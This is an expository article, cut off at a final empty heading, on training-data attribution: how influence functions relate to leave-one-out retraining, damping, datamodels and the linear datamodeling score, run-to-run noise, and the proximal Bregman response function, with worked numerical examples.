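# Retraining from scratch or the local response of a trained model: what training-data attribution should measure

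## Two meanings of "the model without this example"

Training-data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to particular examples in its training data. An attribution method scores each training example by how much it mattered to some behaviour, such as a classification or a factual answer. Developers use the scores to find mislabelled data and to decide what belongs in a dataset. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) also lists credit and compensation for holders of rights in the data among the uses.

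Saying that a training example mattered means comparing the actual model with the model without that example. One way to get this second model is to retrain from scratch with the example left out. Another is to take the trained model, remove the example from the data and let the weights adjust from their current values. The two procedures produce the same result for simple statistical models but often don't for neural networks, so the same example can receive a large score under one and zero under the other. The counterfactual quantity that a score should estimate is called its attribution target, and researchers disagree about which target is right.

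### Training, and leaving one example out

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters and written together as $\theta$. A training example $z$ pairs an input with a target, and the loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how far the model's output lies from that target. Squared error, the square of the difference, is a common choice. The training loss is the average over all $n$ examples:

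$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)$$

Gradient descent lowers this average by repeatedly moving the weights a short distance opposite the gradient $\nabla R$, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A neural network starts from random weights, and each step normally uses a small random batch of examples, so two runs on the same data end with different weights.

Attribution also needs a measured output, which is a single number computed from the trained model that we want to relate to the data. This is usually the loss on a test example, but it can also be a predicted value or a probability. Leave-one-out retraining deletes one example, trains again, and records how the measured output changes. Scoring a whole dataset this way takes one training run per example, which is infeasible for a large model.

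The methods that need less compute rely on curvature. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move in each direction. The higher the curvature in a direction, the less the weights can move that way before the model fits many examples worse.

### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought into modern machine learning an estimate that statisticians had worked with since the 1970s. Write $\hat\theta$ for the trained weights and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for the weights after removal of example $z$. The estimate is

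$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The last factor is the example's own gradient, its pull on the weights at the end of training. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a movement. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points: an example pulling in a direction that few others care about moves the weights further. Multiplying by the gradient of the test loss turns the movement of the weights into a predicted change in that loss. With the sign used here, a positive result means that removing the example makes the test loss worse, so the example was helping. (Koh and Liang state the formula for adding weight to an example, which reverses the sign.)

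The derivation is short if the training loss is strictly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Give example $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ and let $\theta_\varepsilon$ be the new lowest point. The gradient there is zero:

$$\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

Let $\Delta=\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta$. The gradient of $R$ is zero at $\hat\theta$, so at the nearby point $\theta_\varepsilon$ it is approximately $H\Delta$. In the second term, we can replace $\theta_\varepsilon$ with $\hat\theta$ because the resulting error is a product of two small quantities. This gives $H\Delta+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx 0$, so $\Delta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Each example has weight $1/n$ in the average, so removing one means setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$, which gives the formula.

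Estimating an average is simple enough to check by hand. Ten numbers have mean 5, and one of them is 14. With half the squared error as the loss, the Hessian is 1 and the gradient of that example is $5-14=-9$, so the formula predicts that deleting it shifts the mean by $-0.9$. The true shift is $-1$. The formula is slightly off because it assumes that the slope at the example's full weight stays constant down to zero weight. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) restates Cook and Weisberg's exact correction for linear regression, which divides the first-order estimate by one minus the example's leverage. Leverage is the rate at which the model's prediction for an example changes with that example's own target. Here it is one tenth, so the corrected estimate is $-0.9/0.9=-1$. In a large dataset where no example stands out, the correction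 hardly matters.

In the strictly convex case, it also makes no difference where retraining begins, because the loss has only one minimum and an optimiser run to convergence reaches it from either random or trained weights. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, note that training further and retraining are then equivalent. So "the model without this example" has a single meaning here, and the influence function gives a first-order estimate of that model.

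### Damping

Neural networks break the assumptions. They often have more weights than training examples, so the weights can move in some directions without changing the training loss. Curvature in those directions is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse. Even for a toy network, *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports multiple eigenvalues (the curvatures along the Hessian's principal directions) at or near zero. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so some curvatures can be negative.

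The usual fix is damping, which adds a positive constant $\lambda$ to every curvature, so that $H+\lambda I$ replaces $H$. In a direction with curvature 0.0001, the undamped formula multiplies an example's pull by 10,000, while damping of 0.01 reduces the factor to about 99. The same damping barely changes the factor in a direction with curvature 5. If the curvature is $-0.002$, the undamped factor is $-500$, which moves the weights the wrong way, and the damped factor is 125. The constant must exceed the size of the most negative curvature to make every factor positive. Many implementations avoid negative curvatures by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs and drops the curvature of the outputs as functions of the weights. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025)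 explains that this matrix has no negative eigenvalues under the usual losses, and that damping then makes it invertible.

Damping changes the problem that an influence function solves, as well as its numerical behaviour. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) show that a damped influence function is the first-order solution to minimising the training loss without the example, plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$, a penalty on distance from the trained weights. Wei and colleagues also justify the penalty on the grounds that the quadratic approximation behind the formula holds only near $\hat\theta$, and the penalty keeps the solution there. Both points are sound, and both tie the estimate more closely to the particular weights that training happened to produce.

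### Two weights, two examples

The two procedures can give different results even for a model with two weights. Suppose the model predicts $a\cdot x_1+b\cdot x_2$, the loss is half the squared error, and training starts from $a=0$, $b=0$. Example 1 has input $(1,0)$ and target 1, and example 2 has input $(1,1)$ and target 3. Gradient descent on both examples ends at $a=1$, $b=2$, where the model fits both exactly. For the test input $(0,1)$, it predicts 2.

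If we leave out example 2 and retrain from scratch, known in the literature as a cold start, only example 1 remains. Its second input is zero, so the gradient of its loss with respect to $b$ is zero. Training gradually raises $a$ from 0 to 1 while $b$ stays at 0, which gives a test prediction of 0.

Warm-start retraining begins from $a=1$, $b=2$ instead. Example 1 already has zero loss there, so the gradient is zero. Training changes neither weight, and the test prediction stays at 2.

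Both runs have converged and exactly minimised the loss on the remaining data. That loss has its minimum along the whole line $a=1$, with any value of $b$, so every point on the line fits example 1 equally well. Bae and colleagues cite the general result that, for quadratic losses, gradient descent ends at the minimum nearest to its starting point. From $(0,0)$ the nearest minimum is $(1,0)$, and from $(1,2)$ it is $(1,2)$ itself. The cold start is no more trustworthy here, because its prediction also depends on the initial value of $b$. If that value had been 5, retraining from scratch would have predicted 5.

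The influence function gives the same answer as the warm start. With both examples present, the Hessian is invertible, so the formula needs no damping. But the gradient of example 2 at the trained weights is zero because the model fits it, so its influence is also zero. Geertsema and Geertsema show that, in general for squared error, influence has the training residual (the gap between target and prediction) as a factor and fades as the fit improves. In this model it is zero for both examples, so it cannot rank them. The prediction still depends on example 2's target. If that target had been 3.1, training on both examples would have ended at $b=2.1$ and the test prediction would have been 2.1. Changing an example's target is a different intervention from changing its weight, and a model can respond to the first but not the second.

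### What a weight penalty repairs

Suppose the developer adds a small penalty on the size of the weights, $\frac{\mu}{2}(a^2+b^2)$ with $\mu=0.01$, to the summed loss. Trained on both examples, the model now ends near $a=1.01$, $b=1.97$. Without example 2, the best value of $b$ is exactly 0, because the penalty pulls $b$ towards zero and the remaining example doesn't constrain it. The minimum is unique, so cold start and warm start both reach it and no longer disagree.

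It is gone only at convergence, and stopping early gives an answer close to the old one. When training starts from the trained weights with a learning rate of 0.1, each step shrinks $b$ by a tenth of a percent. The test prediction is still about 1.78 after 100 steps and takes nearly 700 steps to fall by half.

The influence formula fares worse. It predicts that removing example 2 lowers the test prediction by about 0.02, when the true drop is 1.97. The reason is visible if one turns down the weight of example 2 gradually and retrains to convergence each time:

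| Weight on example 2 | Test prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.95 |
| 0.1 | 1.81 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 |

Nearly all of the change happens as the example's weight approaches zero, but the first-order formula uses only the slope at full weight. Example 2 has a leverage of about 0.99, so the correction multiplies the first-order estimate by about 100 and recovers the right answer. A unique minimum therefore makes the question well posed, but the first-order estimate is accurate only if no example is the sole evidence for what the model learns from it.

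The weight penalty is also easy to confuse with damping, since both add a constant to the curvature and make the minimum unique. But the weight penalty pulls $b$ towards zero, which gives a test prediction of 0 without example 2. A damping penalty pulls the weights towards $(1,2)$, where the original training ended, which gives a prediction of 2.

### Contribution and sensitivity

The dispute is over which of these counterfactuals an attribution score for a neural network should estimate. The traditional position takes leave-one-out retraining as the target and treats any gap between the score and the retraining result as estimation error. Sindlinger and colleagues describe influence functions in those terms, but warn that the standard fixes change what the estimate measures. Bae and colleagues take the other side, arguing that influence functions are good estimates of a local response. A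 local response is any target defined by how the trained model's parameters change when an example's weight in the training loss changes. Their version, the proximal Bregman response function, also keeps the model close to its current predictions. The ambiguity goes back to Koh and Liang, who presented their check on a convolutional network as leave-one-out retraining but started each run from the trained parameters.

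Some of the dispute comes from confusing two kinds of disagreement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, distinguish approximation error, where two methods estimate the same quantity and one is inaccurate, from specification mismatch, where they estimate different quantities. They tested the difference on a regularised logistic regression, which has a single optimum, so they could compute the competing quantities accurately. The ranking of training examples after one gradient step was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking after local re-optimisation. A better estimator would not have closed that gap. This mismatch can occur even in a convex model if one of the procedures stops before convergence.

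Wei and colleagues call the two main targets contribution and sensitivity. Contribution is what an example did during training, and the natural way to measure it is to retrain without the example. Sensitivity is how the finished model reacts to the example now. In the two-weight model, example 2 contributed all of the test prediction, 2 out of 2, but the finished model's sensitivity to its removal is zero. Wei and colleagues turn to sensitivity because many people who study a model have only its final weights, downloaded from a public repository, and cannot rerun its training. That is a good reason to measure sensitivity, but it does not show that sensitivity was what they wanted to know.

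An example's contribution can depend on when it is measured, and an example can have a lasting effect on the weights without a detectable effect on the output chosen for measurement. *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) trained 32 small language models of the GPT-2 design, in runs that matched bit for bit until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, the researchers replaced one row in a batch of 256 with a row containing a 194-token passage. Fifty steps later, models that had trained on a given passage predicted it better than models that had trained on a different one, by 0.039 nats (a unit of loss) for one passage and 0.044 for another. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect either advantage. This null result is informative for the first passage, where they could have detected an effect of 0.025 nats, but weak for the second, where the threshold was 0.079. The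 weights still differed from those of the matched runs without the passage, by 44% of the distance between two runs with different random seeds.

Which quantity matters depends on how it will be used. A rights holder seeking payment for example 2 has a claim based on its contribution, and a sensitivity of zero would be a poor reason to refuse payment. A developer who plans to remove example 2 and continue training from the current weights needs the sensitivity, because a contribution score would mislead them into expecting the prediction to change.

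## Retraining from scratch as the target

The result of retraining without an example depends on what else the developer keeps the same, so an exact definition has to specify those conditions.

Let $A(S,\xi)$ be the weights that a training procedure produces from the dataset $S$. The symbol $\xi$ stands for all the random choices in a run: the initial weights, the order of the batches and any random changes to the inputs. With $f$ as the measured output, the leave-one-out effect of example $z$ in a single run is

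$$\tau(z,\xi)=f\big(A(S\setminus\{z\},\xi)\big)-f\big(A(S,\xi)\big)$$

Leave-group-out retraining removes a whole set of examples instead of one.

The training runs with and without the example use the same architecture, optimiser and learning rate. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, also require the same initial weights. Batches are harder to match, because deleting one row changes what a seeded shuffle produces. Later batches then contain different examples, and the comparison mixes the effect of the example with that of the reshuffle. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, keep the example in the dataset and multiply its loss by zero, which leaves the batches and the number of steps unchanged.

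With large groups, the developer must also choose whether to fix the number of training steps or the number of passes through the data (epochs). In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) train image classifiers for 24 epochs on random halves of a 50,000-image dataset. At 512 images per batch, that takes about 1,170 steps, half the roughly 2,340 that 24 epochs on the full dataset would take. Fixing the number of steps instead would give a different effect, so Li and colleagues define influence only relative to a chosen training process.

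That leaves the random choices. One can hold $\xi$ fixed, which gives same-run retraining and an answer about one particular model, or average over it:

$$\bar\tau(z)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,f\big(A(S\setminus\{z\},\xi)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,f\big(A(S,\xi)\big)$$

In the two-weight model, removing example 2 has an average effect of $-2$ when the starting values are centred on zero, although individual runs vary around that average.

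### Datamodels and the linear datamodeling score

Most current tests against retraining remove large random groups. The approach comes from Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*. A datamodel is a formula that predicts the output of a retrained model from a list of the training examples it saw. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 images for training. They drew random halves of the training set, trained a network from scratch on each half, and recorded the margin on a test image, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They then fitted a linear formula to the results:

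$$f\big(A(S',\xi)\big)\;\approx\;\beta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i\,\mathbf{1}[z_i\in S']$$

The indicator is 1 if example $i$ was in the half $S'$ and 0 if it wasn't. Few training images should matter to any one test image, so the regression penalizes the size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. Each test image gets its own coefficients, but the same 300,000 trained networks are used for every test image.

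On new random halves, the predictions of a plain sum had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margin of 100 networks trained on the same half, even though training a network takes hundreds of steps on a non-convex loss. When the researchers removed deliberately chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full dataset, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.98. For a fifth of the 300 sampled test images, removing fewer than 40 well-chosen training images caused a misclassification. The best of the compared methods that use less compute, which included influence functions, needed more than 600.

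A coefficient $\beta_i$ is roughly the average effect of adding example $i$ to a random half of the data, which can differ from its leave-one-out effect. Suppose two training images are copies of each other and either one is enough to raise an output from 0 to 1. Removing one copy from the full dataset changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. In a random half, the other copy is missing about half the time, so each gets a coefficient of about 0.5. The datamodel therefore correctly predicts the effect of removing both copies, but wrongly predicts a fall of 0.5 from removing one. K and Søgaard make the same point with a classifier whose decision boundary barely moves when one of two neighbouring points is removed but shifts completely when both are.

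Datamodels are too expensive for routine use, but the same kind of experiment can test a cheaper method. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned it into the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, all of the same size, often half the dataset.
2. Train a model from scratch on each subset and record its output on the test example. Many researchers train several models per subset and average them.
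3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores $s_i$ of the examples it contains. The sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predictions and outputs, which compares only their order. It is 1 if the two orders match and near 0 if they are unrelated.
5. Average the result over many test examples.

In symbols, for one test example,

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho_{\text{Spearman}}\Big(\big\{f(A(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\;\big\{\textstyle\sum_{z_i\in S_j}s_i\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

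A method can score well on the LDS even if its values are all ten times too large, because only the order of its predictions counts. It can also score well while misjudging the effect of removing a single example from the full dataset, as with the duplicates. The LDS therefore tests how well a method predicts the effect of large random changes to the data, averaged over the random choices in training if step 2 uses enough runs.

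### The case for retraining

Retraining measures an example's contribution, including effects that no longer show in its gradient, as with example 2 in the two-weight model.

Anyone with the data, the code and enough computing power can also check the results of retraining. Park and colleagues start from the view that an attribution method is useful insofar as it predicts what a model would do if trained on different data. They consider other ways of evaluating methods weaker. Judging the top-scoring examples by eye is subjective, and two images can look alike without one influencing the model's answer on the other. Success at a task such as finding mislabelled data is a useful proxy, but the results may depend on peculiarities of the task.

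Retraining also matches a common decision. A team choosing data for its next model will train that model from new initial weights, probably with whole sources added or dropped, so knowing how the current weights would respond to a small change is of little use. K and Søgaard argue along these lines that an example flagged as mislabelled should be likely to harm other models too. Ilyas and colleagues stress that a datamodel describes the class of models a training procedure might produce from the data, not a specific one. Such a description is much better suited to planning a new training run than to explaining why a deployed model gave a particular answer.

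### Early tests of influence functions

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) is the best-known attempt to check influence functions on deep networks. It starts with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, where the Hessian can be computed exactly. For a tiny network trained with weight decay, influence scores and retraining results had a rank correlation of 0.97. Without weight decay, the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

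They then moved to larger networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each network they took two test images, one with the highest loss and one with a middling loss, and removed the 40 training images with the largest influence scores one at a time. These are the rank correlations for some of the networks trained with weight decay, ordered roughly from shallow to deep:

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, middling loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, middling loss |
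|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Agreement mostly falls with depth, though each correlation comes from a single test image. Weight decay didn't always help, since the ResNet-18 correlation for the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image was 0.69 without it. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15.

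For years researchers cited these numbers as evidence that influence functions fail to predict retraining. But like Koh and Liang, Basu and colleagues restarted from the trained weights, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they trained for only about 6% of the original number of steps. Although they found similar correlations when they compared this procedure with retraining from scratch, most of their results concern a short warm start. When they trained the original ImageNet model for two more epochs on all the data, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.68. The model was still drifting, and the drift could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph out of 1.2 million.

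K and Søgaard tested whether leave-one-out retraining gives consistent results. They trained small networks to tell apart two digits or two letters, using about 1,000 training examples, and measured leave-one-out effects by retraining. When they repeated this with different initial weights, the two sets of effects had a rank correlation of 0.04 for the digits and 0.004 for the letters. Changing only the data order or only the batch size gave correlations no higher than 0.12. Influence functions were just as unstable. Averaging over 20 models raised the linear correlation between leave-one-out effects to 0.60 for the digits but left it near zero for the letters. K and Søgaard concluded that leave-one-out retraining cannot serve as a gold standard and proposed testing attribution methods on their ability to find deliberately poisoned examples.

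The instability is real, but these tasks probably exaggerate it. The classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate, so most test losses were presumably close to zero, and removing one training example could hardly change them. A stable score can also be wrong. For example, ranking training examples alphabetically by file name would be perfectly stable but would not measure their effect on the model.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the 2020 results. They ran the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation, which suggests that the earlier trend on Iris was partly chance. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, agreement dropped sharply in larger networks, but they attributed this to how agreement was tested. During warm-start retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but fluctuated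 on MNIST, a sign that the network was leaving the minimum it had started from. They also showed two cases with a rank correlation of 0.85, one where the estimated changes closely matched the real ones and one where they were far off.

They concluded that there was no evidence that influence functions are inaccurate. That goes too far in the other direction, because a test too poor to show that a method fails also can't show that it works. An unexplained mismatch remained, which Bae and colleagues had by then split into five separate sources of error.

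### One example against the noise between runs

Nguyen and colleagues directly measured how the effect of one training example compares with the variation between runs. They used 150 training images of three digits and 500 from CIFAR-10, datasets small enough to test every pair of training and test images. For each training image, they trained ten networks with it and ten without, and took five late checkpoints from each run. They then tested whether the change in loss for each pair differed from zero.

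When each run had its own initial weights, the p-value (the probability of seeing a difference this large if the example had no effect) averaged 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for CIFAR-10. When all runs shared their initial weights and only the batches varied, the averages were 0.025 and 0.49. Using a larger network, a vision transformer, raised the digits average from 0.025 to 0.79. A well-calibrated test averages 0.5 when nothing has an effect, so the 0.69 suggests that this test overstates the noise and that its p-values are more useful as comparisons than as literal probabilities. The standard deviation of an example's effect across runs often exceeds the average size of the effect.

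Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attributions only for pairs of training and test examples where the effect is large relative to the noise. Such pairs were rare but appeared in most of the experiments. If a model has none, they say, attribution can't be used on it. But finding these pairs takes the repeated retraining that attribution methods are meant to avoid. The spread of influence scores between runs, which takes less compute to measure, may partly solve this by flagging unreliable pairs. In the digits experiment, pairs whose influence scores varied a lot between runs also tended to have retraining effects that varied a lot. The average influence scores didn't correlate with the average retraining effects at all, but with only ten runs on each side, noise in the retraining effects could account for some of that.

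Removing larger groups makes the effect easier to detect. *RL-IF* (2026), a study of attribution for agents that learn by trial and error, adds the LDS to its leave-one-out tests for this reason. But noise affects the LDS too. Vary and colleagues define a ratio $\lambda$, the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets once the run-to-run noise is averaged out. With $R$ runs per subset, noise reduces the ordinary (Pearson) correlation from its true value $\rho$ to

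$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

Setting $\rho=1$ gives the highest score that even a perfect method could expect:

| Model and data | $\lambda$ | Ceiling, one run per subset | Ceiling, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT on QNLI (question answering) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 (encyclopedia text) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

An LDS of 0.4 therefore means something different on CIFAR-10 than on the language tasks. The two language models start each run from the same pretrained weights, so "from scratch" for them means from the start of fine-tuning. Sharing the starting weights across runs is probably one reason for their low noise.

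The CIFAR-10 ratio also gives a rough estimate of one image's effect. If effects simply add up, the variance between random halves of 50,000 images is 12,500 times the mean squared effect of a single image. The variance between runs is 3.43 times as large as that, so the typical effect of one image is about 1/200 of the standard deviation between runs. Detecting an effect of that size at two standard errors would take more than 300,000 independent runs with the image and as many without it. A few images have far larger effects, which fits the finding that trustworthy pairs are rare but do exist.

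Influence functions predict retraining to some degree once researchers allow for noise. On GPT-2 and WikiText-2, Vary and colleagues averaged influence scores from ten models, using an efficient approximation to the curvature, and obtained an LDS of 0.46 against a ceiling of 0.96. The scores account for roughly a quarter of the real variation between subsets. They may be most reliable for the most influential examples. TRAK, the attribution method that Park and colleagues introduced with the LDS, treats the network as linear around its trained weights. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), this approximation introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones, at least for models with fewer parameters than training examples.

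### Cost and access

Park and colleagues estimate that computing a linear datamodeling score (LDS) takes 100 to 500 trained models and that fitting datamodels can take hundreds of thousands. Training this many models is feasible on CIFAR-10 because a network trains in 17 seconds, and Ilyas and colleagues could train 40,000 a day on one machine with eight GPUs. Vary and colleagues estimated the noise and corrected for it, which let them match the accuracy of the usual five-run evaluation with two to five times fewer training runs.

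Other questions would require too many retraining runs to answer with any realistic amount of compute. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, treat retraining without a group of examples as the natural ground truth, but point out that finding the most influential group of a given size means searching every combination. A dataset of 50,000 examples has about 20 trillion groups of three.

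Retraining a large language model from scratch means repeating all of pre-training, which even the developer can rarely justify just for attribution. Outsiders usually lack the training data, the exact training procedure and the computing power. A rights holder whose claim depends on how much their work contributed to the model therefore can't measure that contribution, and has to rely on the developer or on an estimate.

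Retraining also takes too much compute for anyone to check the estimates on the largest models, where they matter most. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports the LDS for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. For a model with 70 billion, it instead reports a tail-patch score, which measures how the finished model changes after a little more training on the examples the method selected.

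## The proximal Bregman response: the question influence functions answer

On most deep networks, influence functions do a poor job of predicting what happens after retraining without a single example. Bae and colleagues set out to find where the mismatch comes from. They began with retraining from scratch and changed one thing at a time until they arrived at an influence estimate. That took five changes, each of which adds a difference that they could measure separately:

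| Change | Resulting difference |
|---|---|
| Start from the trained weights, not the initial ones | Warm-start gap |
| Penalise distance from the trained weights | Proximity gap |
| Replace the training loss with one that the trained weights already minimise | Non-convergence gap |
| Replace the objective with a local approximation | Linearization error |
| Solve the resulting equations approximately | Solver error |

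They call a difference a "gap" when the two quantities being compared are correct answers to different questions, and an "error" when one is an inaccurate version of the other. Li and colleagues later made the same distinction between specification mismatch and approximation error. A better estimator would reduce the linearization and solver errors but not the three gaps.

### The five differences

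When the loss has many minima, cold and warm starts can disagree, as they did in the two-weight model. This disagreement is the warm-start gap. An influence function is a slope at the trained weights, so it is naturally connected to the warm start but not to the initial weights.

Damping produces the proximity gap. It penalises distance from the trained weights, so a damped influence function should not be compared with an ordinary warm start. For quadratic losses, stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to penalising distance from the starting point. Bae and colleagues therefore read the damped response as roughly where the weights would be after a limited number of steps from the trained model.

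The non-convergence gap exists because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save compute or avoid overfitting. The training gradient isn't zero at that point, so further training moves the weights even if no example is removed. Bae and colleagues illustrate this with a partly trained classifier that separates points on a plane. After they remove one point in a corner, warm-start retraining shifts the whole decision boundary to fit the other points better, while the influence estimate changes the boundary only near the missing point. They regard the effect of extra training as a nuisance, and argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining to the extent that these functions exclude that effect.

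Linearization error comes from using the slope at an example's full weight to predict the effect of removing the example. It grows with the size of the change and the curvature of the response.

Solver error arises because the matrix in the formula is too large to invert directly. It has one row and one column per weight, so for a network with a million weights it has a trillion entries. In practice, an iterative algorithm such as LiSSA approximates the product of the inverse and a gradient through thousands of small corrections. The estimate converges most slowly in directions with low curvature, so stopping LiSSA early leaves it too small in those directions, much as extra damping would.

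### The PBRF objective

The non-convergence gap calls for an objective that the trained weights already minimise, so that nothing moves until someone changes an example's weight. Bae and colleagues constructed one and named its solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights at which training stopped, converged or not. Write $h(x_i,\theta)$ for the network's output on example $i$, $\hat y_i=h(x_i,\hat\theta)$ for the trained model's output, and $\ell(y,t_i)$ for the loss of an output $y$ on target $t_i$. The PBRF is

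$$\theta_\varepsilon=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(h(x_i,\theta),\hat y_i\big)\;+\;\varepsilon\,L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$$

with $\varepsilon=-1/n$ for removal. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the vertical distance between a convex function and its tangent line:

$$D_i(y,\hat y_i)=\ell(y,t_i)-\ell(\hat y_i,t_i)-\nabla_y\ell(\hat y_i,t_i)^\top(y-\hat y_i)$$

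The sum of divergences keeps the new model's predictions on the training data close to the old ones. The usual losses are convex as functions of the output, so each divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero when the prediction hasn't changed. For half the squared error, it is $\frac12(y-\hat y_i)^2$. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities. The original targets drop out in both cases, and minimising this term is the same as training with the trained model's own predictions in place of the labels.

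The middle term changes the weight of example $z$. At $\varepsilon=-1/n$ this term is negative, so minimising the objective pushes the loss on $z$ up. The last term, the damping penalty, keeps the model's weights close to $\hat\theta$.

"Push the loss up" may sound like an instruction to get $z$ as wrong as possible. It is milder than that, because the sum of divergences includes one for $z$ itself. At full removal, the two terms that involve $z$ partly cancel:

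$$\frac{1}{n}D_z(y,\hat y_z)-\frac{1}{n}\ell(y,t_z)=-\frac{1}{n}\nabla_y\ell(\hat y_z,t_z)^\top(y-\hat y_z)+\text{constant}$$

This leaves a constant push on the output for $z$, in the direction that raises its loss, while the other divergences hold the remaining predictions in place. The worse the trained model fits $z$, the stronger the push. If the fit is exact, there is no push and the weights do not change.

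That explains why the estimated influence of example 2 was zero in the two-weight model, which fitted that example exactly. The estimate was accurate for the PBRF, which also leaves the test prediction at 2. However, the PBRF does not measure how example 2 affected the model earlier in training.

### From the PBRF to the influence function

Let $\Delta=\theta-\hat\theta$. Linearizing the PBRF takes three replacements, all of which are accurate for small $\Delta$:

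1. Replace each network output with its tangent, $h(x_i,\theta)\approx\hat y_i+J_i\Delta$, where $J_i$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights.
2. Replace the loss with its second-order expansion around $\hat y_i$. The divergence subtracts the constant and linear parts, which leaves $D_i\approx\frac12\Delta^\top J_i^\top H_iJ_i\Delta$, where $H_i$ is the curvature of the loss as a function of the output.
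3. Replace the loss on $z$ with its tangent, $L(z,\theta)\approx L(z,\hat\theta)+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^\top\Delta$.

The average of the matrices $J_i^\top H_iJ_i$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, so apart from a constant the objective becomes

$$\frac12\,\Delta^\top(G+\lambda I)\,\Delta+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^\top\Delta$$

Setting its gradient to zero gives $(G+\lambda I)\Delta=-\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. With $\varepsilon=-1/n$,

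$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

This is the damped influence function with the Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. (In their own version of the derivation, Bae and colleagues leave out the factor of one half in step 2 and the factor of two that it cancels. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, include it when they extend the derivation to groups of examples.)

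The Gauss–Newton matrix omits the Hessian's term for how the network's outputs curve as the weights change, but for the PBRF that term is zero at the trained weights. The term multiplies the curvature of the outputs by the slope of each divergence, and that slope is zero because each divergence is at its minimum at $\hat y_i$. $G+\lambda I$ is therefore the exact Hessian of the PBRF objective at the trained weights. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, derive the same formula directly from the implicit function theorem, without linearizing the network first. They add that the objective is well defined even when the network has more weights than examples or is not fully trained, cases where the classical influence function has no clear meaning.

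*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) describes damped Gauss–Newton influence as exact for the PBRF, meaning that it exactly equals the slope of the response. The full response to removing an example can still differ from the linear estimate based on that slope.

### An example with one weight

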